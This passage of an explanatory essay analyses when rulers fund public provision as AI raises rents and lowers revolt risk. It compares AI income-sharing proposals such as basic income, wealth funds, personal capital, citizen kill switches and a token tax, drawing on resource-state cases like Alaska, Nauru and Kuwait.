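In the opening section's example, a ruler with rent of 100 paid 10 for provision because it cut his risk of losing power from 20 to 5 per cent. AI could make provision cheaper or increase the rent, and either change would give him more reason to provide. It could also lower the risk of revolt, which would give him less.

| Situation (provision costs 2) | Expects to keep without provision | Expects to keep with provision | Choice |
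|---|---|---|---|
| Rent 100; risks 20% and 5% | 80 | 98 × 0.95 = 93.1 | Provide |
| Rent 100; risks 1% and 0.5% | 99 | 98 × 0.995 = 97.5 | Cut |
| Rent 1,000; risks 1% and 0.5% | 990 | 998 × 0.995 = 993.0 | Provide |
| Rent 1,000; risk 0.1% either way | 999 | 998 × 0.999 = 997.0 | Cut |

If R is the rent, p the risk without provision and q the risk with it, the most he will pay is

R × (p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

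With the original rent and risks, that limit is 15.8. Once AI has reduced the risks to 1 and 0.5 per cent, the limit falls to 0.5, so the ruler would not pay for provision even if its cost fell by four-fifths to 2. If the rent then grew tenfold, the limit would rise to 5 and he would pay for that provision. But if provision also grew tenfold, it would cost 20 and he would cut it. A selfish ruler who is rich and almost safe might therefore keep people at a fixed minimum even as the economy grew much larger.

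A selfish ruler pays nothing, however rich he is, if provision does not make him safer, as in the last row. But at a rent of 1,000, provision would cost him only 0.2 per cent of his income, so even weak feelings of kindness, pride or religious duty would be enough to keep it going. These motives may explain part of Qatar's record. Provision that depends on them would continue only if every later ruler had them too.

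### Which proposals would prevent which failures

Trammell and Ho arrange proposals for sharing AI income by how much control they give people over the capital that earns it. Charity from the owners gives none. Under a universal basic income, in which the government pays everyone cash, people have control only through their votes. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder on their behalf, and "universal basic capital" gives each person shares of their own. The proposal that gives people the most control adds "kill switches" that would let them shut down or even destroy some of the machines.

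Provision in the resource states failed when governments cut it, attached conditions to it or removed recipients, and when the underlying money was lost. None of the proposals deals with all four problems. The judgements in the table are based on those cases.

| Proposal | Failure it would help prevent | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Universal cash payments | Conditions | A government can reduce the payment every year |
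| Public wealth fund | Loss of the money | A government can keep or divert the income |
| Personal capital | Cuts | Owners can sell their shares, lose them or have them confiscated |
| Kill switches | Cuts and confiscation | Accidents, sabotage and blackmail |
| Token tax | Loss of the money | A government need not share what it collects |

Steffen Hertog has argued for cash grants in the Gulf to replace cheap energy and unnecessary public jobs. Project Syndicate's *The Case for an Arabian Universal Basic Income* presents direct wealth sharing as possibly the only politically feasible way to reform bloated public sectors there. An unconditional grant would give officials fewer opportunities to reward loyalty than public jobs do. Because everyone would receive the same amount, everyone would notice a cut. But Alaskans lost part of their dividend even though they noticed the cut. A grant limited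 to citizens would also do nothing for foreigners or for people like the Kuwaitis who lost their nationality. And a ruler has to want to share the money, so the idea is of little use in Equatorial Guinea.

Whether AI could pay for a basic income is a separate question, which Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, tries to answer with a growth model. The payment in the model is worth 11 per cent of GDP, and no new jobs replace those that AI takes. To balance its budget, the government needs

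(public share of AI profits) × (profits as a share of GDP) = 11%

before allowing for costs. At a public share of 15 per cent, which Nayebi takes as the current level, profits would have to reach 73 per cent of GDP. At a share of 33 per cent, they would need to reach only 33 per cent. Nayebi calculates that this increase would halve the AI productivity required, from between five and six times that of existing automation to about three times. Monopoly also makes the payment easier to fund, because it raises profits. The market that pays for a basic income most easily is therefore one in which a few companies hold a great deal of power. Nayebi assumes that the government pays out what it collects, so the model shows what a state could afford and cannot show how secure the payment would be.

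A public wealth fund has one clear advantage over a tax on profits because, as Trammell and Ho point out, a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company moves. But as in Alaska, rules that protect the fund's capital would not protect its payments. A fund that invested mainly in AI companies would also add to a country's risks, since a slump in the industry would reduce both tax revenue and savings. Norway avoids much of this risk by investing its oil money across foreign markets.

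Giving people their own shares would make the income harder to cut, because no legislature would have to approve it each year. People could also defend their legal claim in court, as Nauru's landowners did. Trammell and Ho suggest that a state might hand out capital, rather than cash people could use to buy it, because many people might save too little, wide ownership could protect everyone from a powerful few, and investing on a large scale may be cheaper. Governments might have to forbid people to sell their shares, and would need new capital for each generation. The shares would be safe only if courts enforced ownership, and a government that can cancel a person's citizenship could probably take away their shares too.

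Kill switches are meant to solve that last problem by restoring something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea "might sound cartoonish" and would carry immense risks if done badly. But it does address a weakness in most of the cases, where citizens had nothing to withhold. Venezuela's striking oil workers could withhold their labor, but Chávez could dismiss them. A government could not dismiss people who owned the machines, but one with automated police might seize the machines or disable the switches before anyone used them.

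A token tax would raise money without giving people any control over capital. Tokens are the small units of text or other data that AI models process, and companies already charge customers by the token. The tax would be a percentage of what providers bill, such as 10 per cent. Cloud computing companies would first check the token counts from outside the system. If that check failed, they would apply a standard rate for that type of model, and finally they would inspect the system itself.

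Irwin and colleagues want governments to collect the tax where people use the AI, regardless of which country hosts the model. Theirs is the only one of these proposals designed to give poorer countries revenue from AI they do not own, although they acknowledge that the countries that dominate AI might block it. They also want to tax only final consumption and exempt services that one business sells to another. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no token tax on the AI, so the tax would not remove the financial advantage of automating jobs, even though removing it is one of the main reasons they give for taxing automation.

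Drago and Laine would rather keep people from becoming dependent. They want to protect the world against AI disasters so that fear does not lead governments to centralise control. They also want to spread AI that makes individuals more productive instead of replacing them. If that worked, people would still have labour to withhold, but it seems unlikely to work for long if AI eventually does every job better than a person assisted by AI.

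They also want more democratic institutions. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a response to their essays, proposes citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lot. Such an assembly might have questioned the losses of Nauru's trust sooner, because its members would not have been ministers or won their seats by handing out public jobs. It would still need the power to stop a government that ignored its advice, and even Kuwait's elected assembly could not prevent its own suspension.
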